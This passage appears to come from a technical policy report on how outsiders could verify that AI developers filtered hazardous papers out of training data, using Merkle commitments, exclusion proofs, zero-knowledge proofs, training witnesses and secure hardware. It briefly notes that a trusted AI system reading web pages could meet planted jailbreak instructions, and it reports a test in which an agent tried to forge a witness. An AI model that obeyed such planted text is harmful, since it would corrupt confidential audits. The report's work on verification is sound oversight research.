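Few developers claim complete removal, and extracting one paper would not contradict a claim of 98% recall, though extracting several might. If an outsider tried to extract a representative sample of 400 papers and succeeded with 20, the filter must have missed at least 5% of the sample. A filter with 98% recall would very rarely miss that many. The true share could be much higher, because the outsider would not have found every paper that remained.

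A developer may also be falsely accused, a problem that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines. In the table, a developer that removed every paper still gets ten flags. To clear itself, it would need evidence about the dataset. The model's failure to recite those papers wouldn't be enough, since a model trained on them would usually fail too.

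## The case for cryptographic commitments and proofs of exclusion

A developer could supply that evidence without showing its dataset to anyone. Before training, it would publish a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to that exact dataset. If a government later asked whether a particular paper was in the data, the developer could answer with a proof a few kilobytes long. Anyone with a laptop could check the proof, including a specialist abroad who has no contract with the developer and can't see a regulator's files.

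An exclusion proof would also avoid sampling error. It shows that a given document is not in the committed dataset, however large the dataset is, whereas an auditor who reads 300,000 random documents can easily miss a rare one.

### A tree of eight documents

Commitments rely on hash functions. The widely used SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 32 bytes called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a slightly different input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

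A developer can commit to its corpus with a Merkle tree. It hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains as the commitment. A person can then check a single document without having all the others, which they would need if the developer had hashed the whole corpus as one file.

In this toy tree, eight documents have invented two-digit hashes, sorted from lowest to highest. To combine two values, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. (A real tree would use SHA-256 here, because anyone could work backwards through this rule.)

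```
                  68
          59              13
      54      71      09      98
    07  19  28  41  56  63  80  94
```

The developer publishes only the root, 68. To prove that the document with hash 41 is in the dataset, it reveals the three values needed to climb from 41 to the root, which are 28, 54 and 13. The checker computes:

- 3 × 28 + 7 × 41 = 371, which gives 71
- 3 × 54 + 7 × 71 = 659, which gives 59
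- 3 × 59 + 7 × 13 = 268, which gives 68

The result matches the published root, so the document is in the committed dataset. This is an inclusion proof.

Now someone asks about a document whose hash is 47. In a sorted tree, it would have to be between 41 and 56. The developer gives inclusion proofs for both, and each proof's path to the root shows that leaf's position. The two leaves are fourth and fifth, so no leaf is between them and the document is not in the dataset.

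The exclusion proof works only if the whole tree is sorted. A cheating developer could put the document with hash 47 at the far right, after 80, and publish the root of that tree. The proofs for 41 and 56 would still pass. Someone therefore has to check the order of all the leaves (the hashes in the bottom row), which an auditor could do from the list of hashes without reading any documents.

### Ten billion documents

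The tree scales well because each extra level doubles the number of documents it can hold. A corpus of 10 billion documents needs 34 levels, so an inclusion proof contains about 34 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. An exclusion proof needs two inclusion proofs, so a developer could answer questions about 5,000 papers with about 11 megabytes of proofs. Building the tree also takes little compute. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would hash 40 terabytes of text in about 11 hours.

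The auditor's list of 10 billion hashes would take up 320 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary drive. It would also reveal something about the data, because anyone with a copy of a document can hash it and check whether the hash is on the list. The two neighboring hashes in an exclusion proof reveal a little in the same way. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual remedy, hashing each document together with a secret random number. But then an outsider can't work out where a missing document would have been in the sorted tree. A developer that wants both secrecy and exclusion proofs needs more elaborate cryptography, such as the zero-knowledge proofs described below.

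An exclusion proof also doesn't show that a filter did anything, since the developer may never have collected the paper. To show that the filter removed it, the developer could commit to the raw data as well. A paper that is in the raw tree but not in the filtered tree must have been removed. If a government asked about 1,000 hazardous papers in the raw tree and the developer could prove that 980 of them were missing from the filtered tree, the filter's recall on that list would be 98%.

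A third commitment could cover the removed documents. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses a similar record for data that people have asked a company to delete, and each later update comes with a proof that none of that data has been added back. A developer could use the same method to show that papers it removed before pretraining were not added back in midtraining.

### Comparing two secret lists

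A government may not want to reveal which papers it is asking about, because a list of the most dangerous ones would be useful to a terrorist. Private set intersection lets two parties find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

In one version, each side masks its documents by turning them into numbers, raising each number to a secret power and keeping only the remainder after dividing by an agreed number. Suppose the agreed number is 23, the government's secret power is 3 and the developer's is 5. Both have a paper whose number is 2.

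- The government masks its copy: 2³ = 8. The developer masks that again: 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16.
- The developer masks its own copy: 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9. The government masks that again: 9³ leaves a remainder of 16.

The results match because the masks can be applied in either order. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, neither side can undo the other's mask. If the developer shuffles the government's entries before returning them, the government learns only how many of its papers are in the corpus.

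A dishonest developer could leave the hazardous papers out of the comparison. Preventing this would require the developer to prove that its masked numbers came from the committed tree, which adds a lot of computation. The developer, in turn, can't see the government's list, so it can't tell whether the list contains dangerous papers or copyrighted novels. An independent body that both sides trust could inspect the list and sign it beforehand.

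Private matching of this kind finds only exact copies. To find documents with the same meaning, a trusted AI system could read both collections and report only a number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI systems could do this confidential work within one to four years, but warns that they would have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. This is a concern here because any of the billions of web pages the system reads could contain instructions aimed at it.

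### Proving that a filter ran

Lists cover only known documents. A filtering claim concerns a whole category, so a more useful proof would cover the filter itself. For example, a developer might prove that a particular classifier scored every document in the committed dataset below 0.0105.

A developer could support a claim that it excluded certain data with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for checking claims of this kind. The developer publishes commitments to its data and model. An outsider then proposes a calculation, and the developer runs it privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation correctly on the committed data. The developer can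 refuse a calculation that would reveal too much, such as one that prints the dataset.

In one test, researchers proved that none of the images in a small training set of flower photographs closely resembled a copyright holder's image. This form of exclusion proof can catch near-copies. The proof cost $108, or about 10 cents per image.

The classifier can also stay secret. The developer commits to it cryptographically before an official sends 400 hazardous test documents, then proves what scores the committed classifier gives them. The official learns the filter's recall on those documents without seeing the classifier or the developer's corpus.

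Some filters also rely on human judgment, such as a biologist's decisions on borderline cases. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that depends on an outside source such as human judgment, even if the prover and verifier have much more time than the computation took. The problem goes away if the source digitally signs each answer. A developer that wants to prove its filtering later should therefore have its biologists sign their decisions when they make them. The proof would then show what the biologists decided, but not whether they were right.

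### Rules about categories of data

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) applies these ideas to fine-tuning. Each entry in its Merkle tree includes an example's text, source, license, preprocessing method and policy tags. Before training, the developer publishes the tree's root and a hash of the training rules, which include a limit on how much of each category the model may see. Proofs generated during training show that every batch came from the committed data and stayed within those limits.

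One simulated policy capped medical examples at 5% of each pass through the data. An auditor could confirm compliance in under 200 milliseconds without seeing any examples. A cap of zero would amount to a claim that all medical examples had been filtered out.

The method's weak point is that it relies on the developer's own tags. If a developer tags a protocol for growing a dangerous virus as "general", it will count as general in the proof. The proof shows that the developer followed its tags, but someone still has to check them against the documents. The method also covers only fine-tuning and takes the original model as given, so it would reveal nothing about hazardous papers in the pretraining data.

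*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies how a developer could prove what share of its records have some property, such as what share of X-rays come from women. For a filter, the property could be a score above the filter's threshold, and the developer would have to prove that the share is zero.

The cryptographic method splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two companies. To share the number 1, for example, the developer could send 37 to one company and 64 to the other. The parts add up to 101, and the companies have agreed to ignore the hundreds, which leaves 1. Neither company can learn the number from its own part. Together they can calculate totals without revealing the individual numbers, provided that they follow the protocol and don't pool their parts.

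This takes a lot of computation, mostly because the companies must also train the model on the split data to show that it came from that dataset. Duddu and colleagues therefore begin with a statistical test that takes less. The checker trains many models on data with and without the property, learns how their weights differ, and looks for the same signs in the developer's model. This is practical for a small X-ray classifier, but for a large language model it would require many pretraining runs with and without the filter.

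### What the proofs would cost

Zero-knowledge proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very large ones. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes over 13 minutes.

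A classifier can be much smaller. According to Xia and colleagues, the DeepProve system can prove up to 174 tokens a minute for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They also list a far faster result from the vendor Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100 chip. Both figures are for generating text, so they are only a rough guide to how fast text could be classified.

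The table applies these speeds to 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. The second row is for the case where a keyword list has already cleared 92% of the documents, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter. It does not include the computation needed to prove that step.

| Documents the proof covers | Tokens | One machine at DeepProve's speed | One chip at Attestable's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 billion | 10 trillion | 109,000 years | 6,000 years |
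| The 8% that the keyword list flagged | 800 billion | 8,700 years | 480 years |
| A random 300,000 | 300 million | 3.3 years | 65 days |

Proving the middle row at Attestable's speed would take about 4.2 million chip-hours, twice as many as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Few companies would use that much compute voluntarily, but the amount is no longer absurd, and a smaller classifier should need less.

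Proving the random sample is already feasible, since 100 machines at DeepProve's speed would finish it in about 12 days. The checker would choose the documents after the developer had published the root, so the developer couldn't swap out the bad ones. If all 300,000 scored below the threshold, the checker would get the same upper limit on bad documents in the whole corpus (fewer than 100,000) as an auditor who read a clean sample of this size, without anyone having to see the documents. But the auditor's specialists might notice hazardous documents that the classifier had missed, which the proof wouldn't reveal.

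A smaller problem is that the proof requires exact arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the classifier to whole numbers. This changes its scores slightly, and a document that originally scored 0.0104 might now score 0.0106 and fail. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that some image classifiers were up to 11 percentage points less accurate with a crude rounding method than with a better one. A developer that plans to offer such proofs should filter with the converted classifier.

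Fine-tuning proofs take less computation in total because there is much less data. Akgül and colleagues needed 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step on a server with two to four large GPUs, so 10,000 steps would take at least 47 hours. Xia and colleagues note that Akgül's paper does not report the size of the model, so it is hard to say how this time would scale.

### A changed comma

If a website reposts a hazardous paper with one comma missing, the copy has a completely different hash. The developer could then truthfully prove that the original is not in its dataset while training on the copy. Shen and colleagues consider this dependence on exact text a key drawback of cryptographic methods, and suggest it may limit the methods mainly to things with a unique form, such as metadata and timestamps.

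A developer can make hash matching less strict. It could remove punctuation and convert the text to lowercase before hashing, so that a difference of one comma doesn't prevent a match. It could also hash every run of 50 consecutive words instead of whole documents. Liu and Sharma similarly let a checker look for fragments by using a rolling hash, which a computer can update quickly as it moves through a text. However, their system supports exclusion queries only when the checker can see the training data.

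For a corpus of 10 billion documents, hashing every 50-word run might produce 7 trillion leaves. An inclusion proof would still need only 43 hashes, but the list of leaves would grow to more than 200 terabytes. The method would also wrongly flag a news story that quotes 50 words from a paper's harmless abstract, and it would miss copies of the paper with one word changed in every 50, as well as rewritten and AI-generated versions.

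Comparing documents by meaning catches more of these, but it requires a proof that a model processed every document. At ZkAudit's 10 cents per item, 10 billion documents would cost about $1 billion. By comparison, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite an average of $13 million for a financial audit of a large US company. Somebody must also decide how similar two documents must be to count as the same, and any cut-off will cause some mistakes.

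### When the developer commits, and to what

A commitment made after training proves little, because a developer could train on unfiltered data, filter it afterwards, build a tree from the clean version and answer every question correctly. The developer therefore has to publish the root before training starts, with a date it can't alter. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests posting the root to an append-only log, a public record that people can add to but not edit.

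A developer that commits early could still cheat by registering the roots of two datasets, one filtered and one not, and later pointing to whichever suited it. The log should therefore show every root the developer registers and which model it is for. The developer would also need to register a new root whenever it added data, including at midtraining and post-training.

The most serious objection to commitments and exclusion proofs, which also applies to inspections, is that they don't show which dataset the developer trained on. A developer could commit to a clean dataset, train on a different one and still produce valid exclusion proofs. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies models relative to a committed dataset, explicitly leaves out attacks in which the provider forges that dataset or chooses it freely. It notes that earlier work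 on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes three separate checks for a developer that has agreed to train only on approved data: that the developer used the data, that it used nothing else, and that the model it released is the one it trained. A commitment fixes the dataset that all three checks refer to, but the checks also need evidence from the training run.

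Without that evidence, a commitment still helps guard against honest mistakes and later changes to the developer's account. A developer that had published its roots could not replace its archive before an inspection without being detected, and an auditor could confirm that the files it was shown were the ones registered before training.

### Whether any developer has done this

No large AI developer appears to have published a cryptographic commitment to its pretraining data. The system cards for gpt-oss, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 don't mention one. The training-data statements that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted under California's AB 2013 are written descriptions. Shen and colleagues note that Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube.

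LAION came close to making a cryptographic commitment when it hashed its original images to guard against tampering. Among language-model developers, Reflection AI already has most of what it would need to make one, because it has a frozen archive of Beam's pretraining data. Hashing that archive and publishing the root hash would have taken perhaps a few days of computing and revealed none of the text.

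## Proving that the released model was trained on the committed data

Even if Reflection AI had published that root hash, an outsider couldn't have told whether Beam was trained on the archive, which is part 4 of a filtering claim. A developer with a genuine commitment could still add undeclared papers to the training batches, train the model further on other data, or accidentally release its unfiltered comparison model.

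Ruling these out requires a proof of training data, which Choi and colleagues define as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. The simplest protocol would be to repeat the whole training run and compare the results. A government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so researchers look for ways to check a run with a small fraction of the computing power it used.

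### Replaying saved checkpoints

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, originally as a way for a developer to prove that it owns a model. Chan and colleagues suggest using it to check training data, in these steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) and records which data it used between them. It also saves the optimizer state, the running averages that many training algorithms use to decide how far to move each weight.
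2. The checker tests whether the first checkpoint looks random, because a model that had already learned from other data would not.
3. The checker picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, the checker starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one.

Replaying the training rarely reproduces the recorded result exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic add up. The checker therefore has to allow some error, measured against how far the weights moved. If the weights moved a distance of 10 between two checkpoints and the replay ends 0.2 away from the recorded result, the error is 2%. A checker who sets the limit too strictly would reject honest developers, but loosening it leaves room for small amounts of undeclared data.

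Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the segments of training in which the weights moved furthest. Chan and colleagues note that no method of choosing segments has a formal security guarantee. Other researchers soon found attacks in which a dishonest developer picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the final model, or constructs training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

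Proof-of-learning also has a weaker goal than verifying a filtering claim requires. It is meant to stop forgeries that take less computation than honest training. This is reasonable for proving ownership, since a thief gains little by using as much computation as the owner did. But a developer that wants to hide hazardous data has already trained the model, and may be willing to use more computation to produce a convincing fake record.

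### A committed seed and a test for recent memories

Choi and colleagues (2023) added two defenses. The first prevents a developer from inventing a clean dataset after training. Training starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In their protocol, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the data order. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore can't realistically find another that fits the same checkpoints.

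The other defense uses the temporary effect described earlier, that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. For each text, the checker computes

memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

A text's memorization is the model's average loss on unseen texts minus its loss on that text. For example, if those losses are 3.2 and 3.1, the memorization is 0.1. A declared text's memorization should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then slowly decline. The checker can look for this jump in about 1% of the texts in every segment, which takes about 1.3% of the computation of the original training run. Replaying segments takes far more computation, so the checker can replay only the suspicious ones.

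The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of cheating:

| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier segments |
| Hides the jump with artificial checkpoints in between | Those checkpoints show no memory of the data they supposedly learned from |
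| Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared texts show no jump in memorization |
| Trains on undeclared data as well | A replay of the right segment |

The memorization test doesn't help with undeclared data, the case that matters for filtering, because the checker can't test texts it doesn't know about. In the simulations, the developer added either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code to one of the 18 segments. The memorization test showed no difference, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment. The checker could therefore choose that segment to replay, and the replay confirmed the cheating. Choi and colleagues concede that their defenses would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

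The hazardous biology data that a developer secretly adds could easily be a small amount. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, saves 18 checkpoints, and secretly adds 8,200 papers of 10,000 tokens each to one segment between checkpoints. The papers make up about 0.01% of that segment, while the smallest addition in the experiments was 5%. Saving more checkpoints would raise the share, but reaching 5% would take hundreds of times as many.

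The protocol also requires the developer to give the verifier its data, weights and code, and the verifier to have hardware that can repeat part of the run. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, replaying one of 18 equal segments would take about 117,000 chip-hours. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this on smaller pieces until one is small enough for the verifier to replay. Their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

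### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma published *Training Witnesses* in September 2026. Instead of occasional checkpoints, their system records every update to the weights. A recording program runs beside the training code and does the following for each update:

1. Before the update, it hashes the batch of data and makes a short fingerprint, called a sketch, of the weights and of the optimizer state.
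2. After the update, it makes new sketches.
3. It uses the record so far to make a random draw, which decides whether to check this update. The trainer has already committed to the result, so it can't behave honestly only when a check is coming.
4. If the draw selects the update (a 1% chance in the main tests), the program repeats it from the same starting point with the declared data and compares the results.
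5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous record, then replaces the signing key.

Anyone who altered an old record would need a key that no longer exists, and would break the link to the next record. A verifier can check the finished chain, which is the witness, as a stream on a single processor core, without storing all of it.

### What the weight sketch adds

Random replays alone would miss any training done between recorded updates. A developer could honestly record update 500, secretly train on hazardous papers for an hour, and then record update 501 from the altered weights. Both updates would pass a replay. The checker therefore has to know that update 501 started from the weights that update 500 produced.

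Saving all the weights after every update would show this, but a model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 400 terabytes over 100,000 updates. A sketch is far smaller. To make one, the program multiplies the weights by fixed sets of numbers, adds up the results and hashes them.

In a toy model with two weights, 3 and 4, and the fixed numbers 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is

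0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

If the developer changes the first weight to 7, the sum becomes 7.4, which reveals the change. To hide it, the developer must also change the second weight to 1, which brings the sum back to 5. In general, if the program computes *l* sums for a row of weights, the developer must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row to hide a change.

A developer could try to find harmful changes that leave every sum the same. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, even restricting the changes to ones that should not affect the sketch's sums. Tiny rounding errors still revealed every altered model they report.

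The sketch also connects the witness to the released model. A verifier who downloads the weights can compute their sketch and a hash of the full checkpoint, then look for both in the chain. This would catch a developer that released its unfiltered comparison model by mistake.

### How many false updates escape

If the program checks each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that *k* false updates all escape is 0.99^*k*:

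| False updates | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 78% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 459 | 1% |

The number of false updates depends on how the developer distributes the undeclared papers across batches. If it puts one of the 8,200 papers in each of 8,200 batches, it will almost certainly get caught. But the papers contain 82 million tokens, which would fit into 21 batches of 4 million tokens, and the checker would miss all 21 false updates 81% of the time. In their tests of inserted text, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly, which makes it easier to detect.

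Banaei and colleagues found that models lose most of the effect of documents they see early in training, so a developer that packs the papers together would do best to use them near the end. A verifier could respond by requiring more checks late in training. If the program checked 10% of the late updates, the chance of all 21 false ones going undetected would fall to 11%.

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a false update, but Liu and Sharma's formal proof doesn't guarantee this. A replay compares the sketches and the entire optimizer state, but only one randomly chosen weight. With a common optimizer such as Adam, undeclared data would normally change the optimizer state, so 0.99^*k* is a reasonable estimate. But if an attacker managed to alter only the weights, and only in ways the sketch doesn't detect, a replay would usually miss the change too. The proof's worst-case bound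 has to cover this attack, so it is much weaker than 0.99^*k*.

### What an outsider can ask

Liu and Sharma define two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a sample was used in training, and is meant to catch a trainer that used data it did not declare. An exclusion query checks that a sample was *not* used, and is meant to catch a trainer that falsely claims to have withheld it. A filtering claim is a claim to have withheld something, so it needs exclusion queries. The two settings that the system covers don't offer the same protection:

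| What the verifier can see | Protection against undeclared data | Protection against false claims of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Yes | Yes |
| Weights only | Yes | No |
| API only | Not covered | Not covered |

Someone who downloaded an open-weight model with a witness could therefore check for undeclared data, but couldn't confirm that a particular virology paper was missing from the declared data. An auditor with contractual access to the data could do both and publish the result.

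The system doesn't cover models available only through an API, because the auditor needs the final weights. An auditor could examine those weights privately, but customers would still have to trust that the API serves the same model. Chan and colleagues propose that the company renting out the computers compare a hash of the deployed weights with a hash of the verified ones. If the developer owns the computers, an auditor with the verified weights could send unusual secret inputs to both the API and the verified model, then compare the probabilities they assign to each token. If only the developer has the weights, Chan and colleagues see little that an auditor can do.

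### What the verifier has to trust

The recording program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker can control nearly everything on those computers but can't copy, alter or imitate one sealed part of the program, which produces the signatures. Their formal proof relies on a zkVM, software that proves cryptographically that it ran a program correctly. To save time, their working version hides the program's code and keys by obfuscation instead. They describe its protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort".

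They did not commission a full professional security audit. As a limited test, they asked an agent running Kimi K3 to forge a valid witness, and it failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that forgery is hard, since US and UK government testers had found Kimi K3 far behind the top US models at cyberattacks. A frontier developer would have stronger models and its own security engineers, and could spend much longer on the attempt.

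The verifier must also have the starting weights. This is a minor issue for a pretraining run that begins with random weights. But if a witness covers only midtraining, the model may have learned hazardous biology before the record began, so verifying a filtering claim about all the data requires a witness for each training stage.

Another rule prevents developers from retrying until they pass. The verifier registers each attempt in advance and treats an abandoned one as a failure. This could cause problems for large training runs, which often stop because of hardware faults. A version for frontier models would need a way to resume after a fault without letting the developer discard a failed check.

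### What recording every update would cost

In the largest test, which used two GPUs to train a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the same overhead applied to gpt-oss-120b, training would have taken up to 400,000 extra chip-hours, which is substantial but far less than training an unfiltered comparison model would take.

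Whether the overhead would be the same is an open question. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained on 16,384 chips, has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the test. Liu and Sharma found that time and memory costs grew steadily with model size up to 2 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but coordinating the recorder across thousands of chips could cause new delays.

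### Proving the training run in zero knowledge

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) describe zero-knowledge proofs of training in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. These let a developer prove that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, and the verifier wouldn't need to trust a sealed program on the developer's computers. In Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning system, for example, swapping in a sample that the rules don't allow makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability. Such a proof covers every update, so packing the hazardous papers into a few batches wouldn't help a developer hide them.

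*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier's program has to encode it, and that this procedure is often a trade secret.

Speed is the larger obstacle. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, and Liu and Sharma cite a speed of under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, VeriLoRA, that takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA covers only a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, in which the main weights stay fixed and a small add-on is trained. An earlier estimate for frontier training put the overhead at about 500,000 times the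 original computation, which means that proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

Some newer systems avoid proving each training step. According to Xia and colleagues, one such system instead proves that a committed checkpoint performs as well as the developer claims on inputs that an auditor picks. For a model with 13 billion parameters, most of the work takes about two minutes, regardless of how long training took. This could expose a developer that exaggerated its model's performance, but it can't verify a filtering claim, because a model trained on the same data plus 8,200 hazardous papers could perform just as well.

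### The plan for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a better design could remove most of this cost. Their plan is to prove randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Separate devices on the network hash the data that passes between machines.
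3. The auditor picks a step. The developer repeats it and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen numbers within it are correct and match the published hashes.

If 1% of the numbers in one of these results are wrong, a check of 4,605 numbers chosen at random has a probability of 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20, of missing every wrong one. The proof can therefore give very strong evidence about whether a step that the auditor picks contains a large error.

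For Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. If training took 100,000 steps, proving all of them would cost $1.4 billion, while training the model cost roughly $100 million. They instead suggest proving ten full steps and running about 10,600 smaller checks, which would cost about $326,000 in total. Changes to the training run would add 2% to 10% to its cost.

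Undeclared data can still escape in the steps that nobody checks. If an auditor samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000, a single false one has a 99% chance of escaping, the same as in Liu and Sharma's system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also give a formula for data spread through the run. If the developer trains on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the inputs will expose it with probability

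1 − *α*^(−*Q*)

Seven checks give an auditor a 99% chance of catching a developer that doubled its data. But if a developer added 8,200 documents to a corpus of 410 million, *α* would be about 1.00002, and the auditor would need about 230,000 checks for the same chance. The plan mainly targets violations of limits on total computing power, where the cheating would be large, and a small amount of dangerous text is much harder to detect.

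It does have one feature designed to check content. Before training, the developer could commit to a limit on the share of its data that a classifier flags, and the proofs would test sampled documents against that limit. This would tie the filter and the training run to the same commitment, but the classifier would have to be public.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept for the plan would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each weight should change. They say nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The base design leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters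 for each token.

Every repeated step must also match the original to the last bit. Forcing the chips to do arithmetic in a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. Chips occasionally make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse for a deliberate change.

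### Attestation by secure hardware

Developers could also train the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated mode of a processor that protects the code and data inside it and can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about what it ran. For a filtering claim, the attestation would give the hash of the training program, the root of the dataset it read, and the hash of the weights it produced. Anyone could then compare the weights' hash with the hash of the released file.

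Training the model inside a secure environment avoids the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs and could cover every update, including the 21 that random checks would probably miss. Someone would still have to read the training program, because a program that downloads extra papers could receive a valid attestation. Developers often compress a model before release, which changes its hash, so the compression would also have to happen inside the secure environment.

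Xia and colleagues note that the verifier must trust both the chip's manufacturer and the design of the secure environment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements because only a few companies make such chips. They also say the secure mode on current Nvidia chips can't continuously hash the data that chips within one machine exchange during training. They estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install, and that open designs would take longer.

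Monitoring the information that enters and leaves a data center may require less trust in its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic commitment to all of this information. The committed record would then include any hazardous papers brought in during training, though it might not include papers already stored inside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that also relies on devices that monitor the network. The preferred plan there is to evaluate random samples of the records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

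### Who would have to adopt these methods

| Method | Largest test | Extra cost | Would it catch 21 false updates? | Who must act, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' protocol | 1 billion parameters for the memory effect; 124 million for the attacks | About 1.3% of training for the verifier, plus replays | Probably not | A verifier trusted with the data and weights |
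| Liu and Sharma's witnesses | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | About one time in five | Someone to supply and audit the sealed program; an auditor who can see the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the original step | Yes | Nobody |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan | Not built | Estimated at 2% to 10% of training, plus about $326,000 for proofs | Probably not | An auditor with devices on the network; probably Nvidia, whose communication software the plan depends on |
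| Secure hardware | No public example of a frontier pretraining run | Low compared with proofs | Yes, if the chips and the program are sound | Chip makers and data-center operators |

No large developer appears to have used any of these methods for a released model. Research interest is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic has taken part in a related demonstration with OpenMined and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Lawfare reports that the parties could inspect each other's code. This suggests at least one frontier company is willing to experiment with private forms of verification, though inspecting code is a much smaller commitment than recording an entire training run.

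A regulator could start by asking for the records that are easiest to produce. A developer can publish its dataset's root and the hash of its starting weights before training, then save checkpoints and the data order during the run. These records don't prove part 4, but nobody could replay the run later without them.

The full witness system is closest to practical use for research models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have 6.9 billion parameters, about three and a half times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. A team training a successor to these models could publish a witness alongside it, and anyone with access to the weights and data could then check that the model was trained on the filtered corpus.

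## Does removing documents remove the hazardous content?

A developer could prove that it trained the released model on a filtered corpus, but whether the model therefore lacks the hazardous knowledge is a separate question. People who would check the data and people who would test the model disagree about the answer.

Those who favor checking the data assume that a model can't generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, states this assumption directly. Those who favor testing reply that a list of removed documents reveals little about what the model learned from the remaining ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to a model's abilities.

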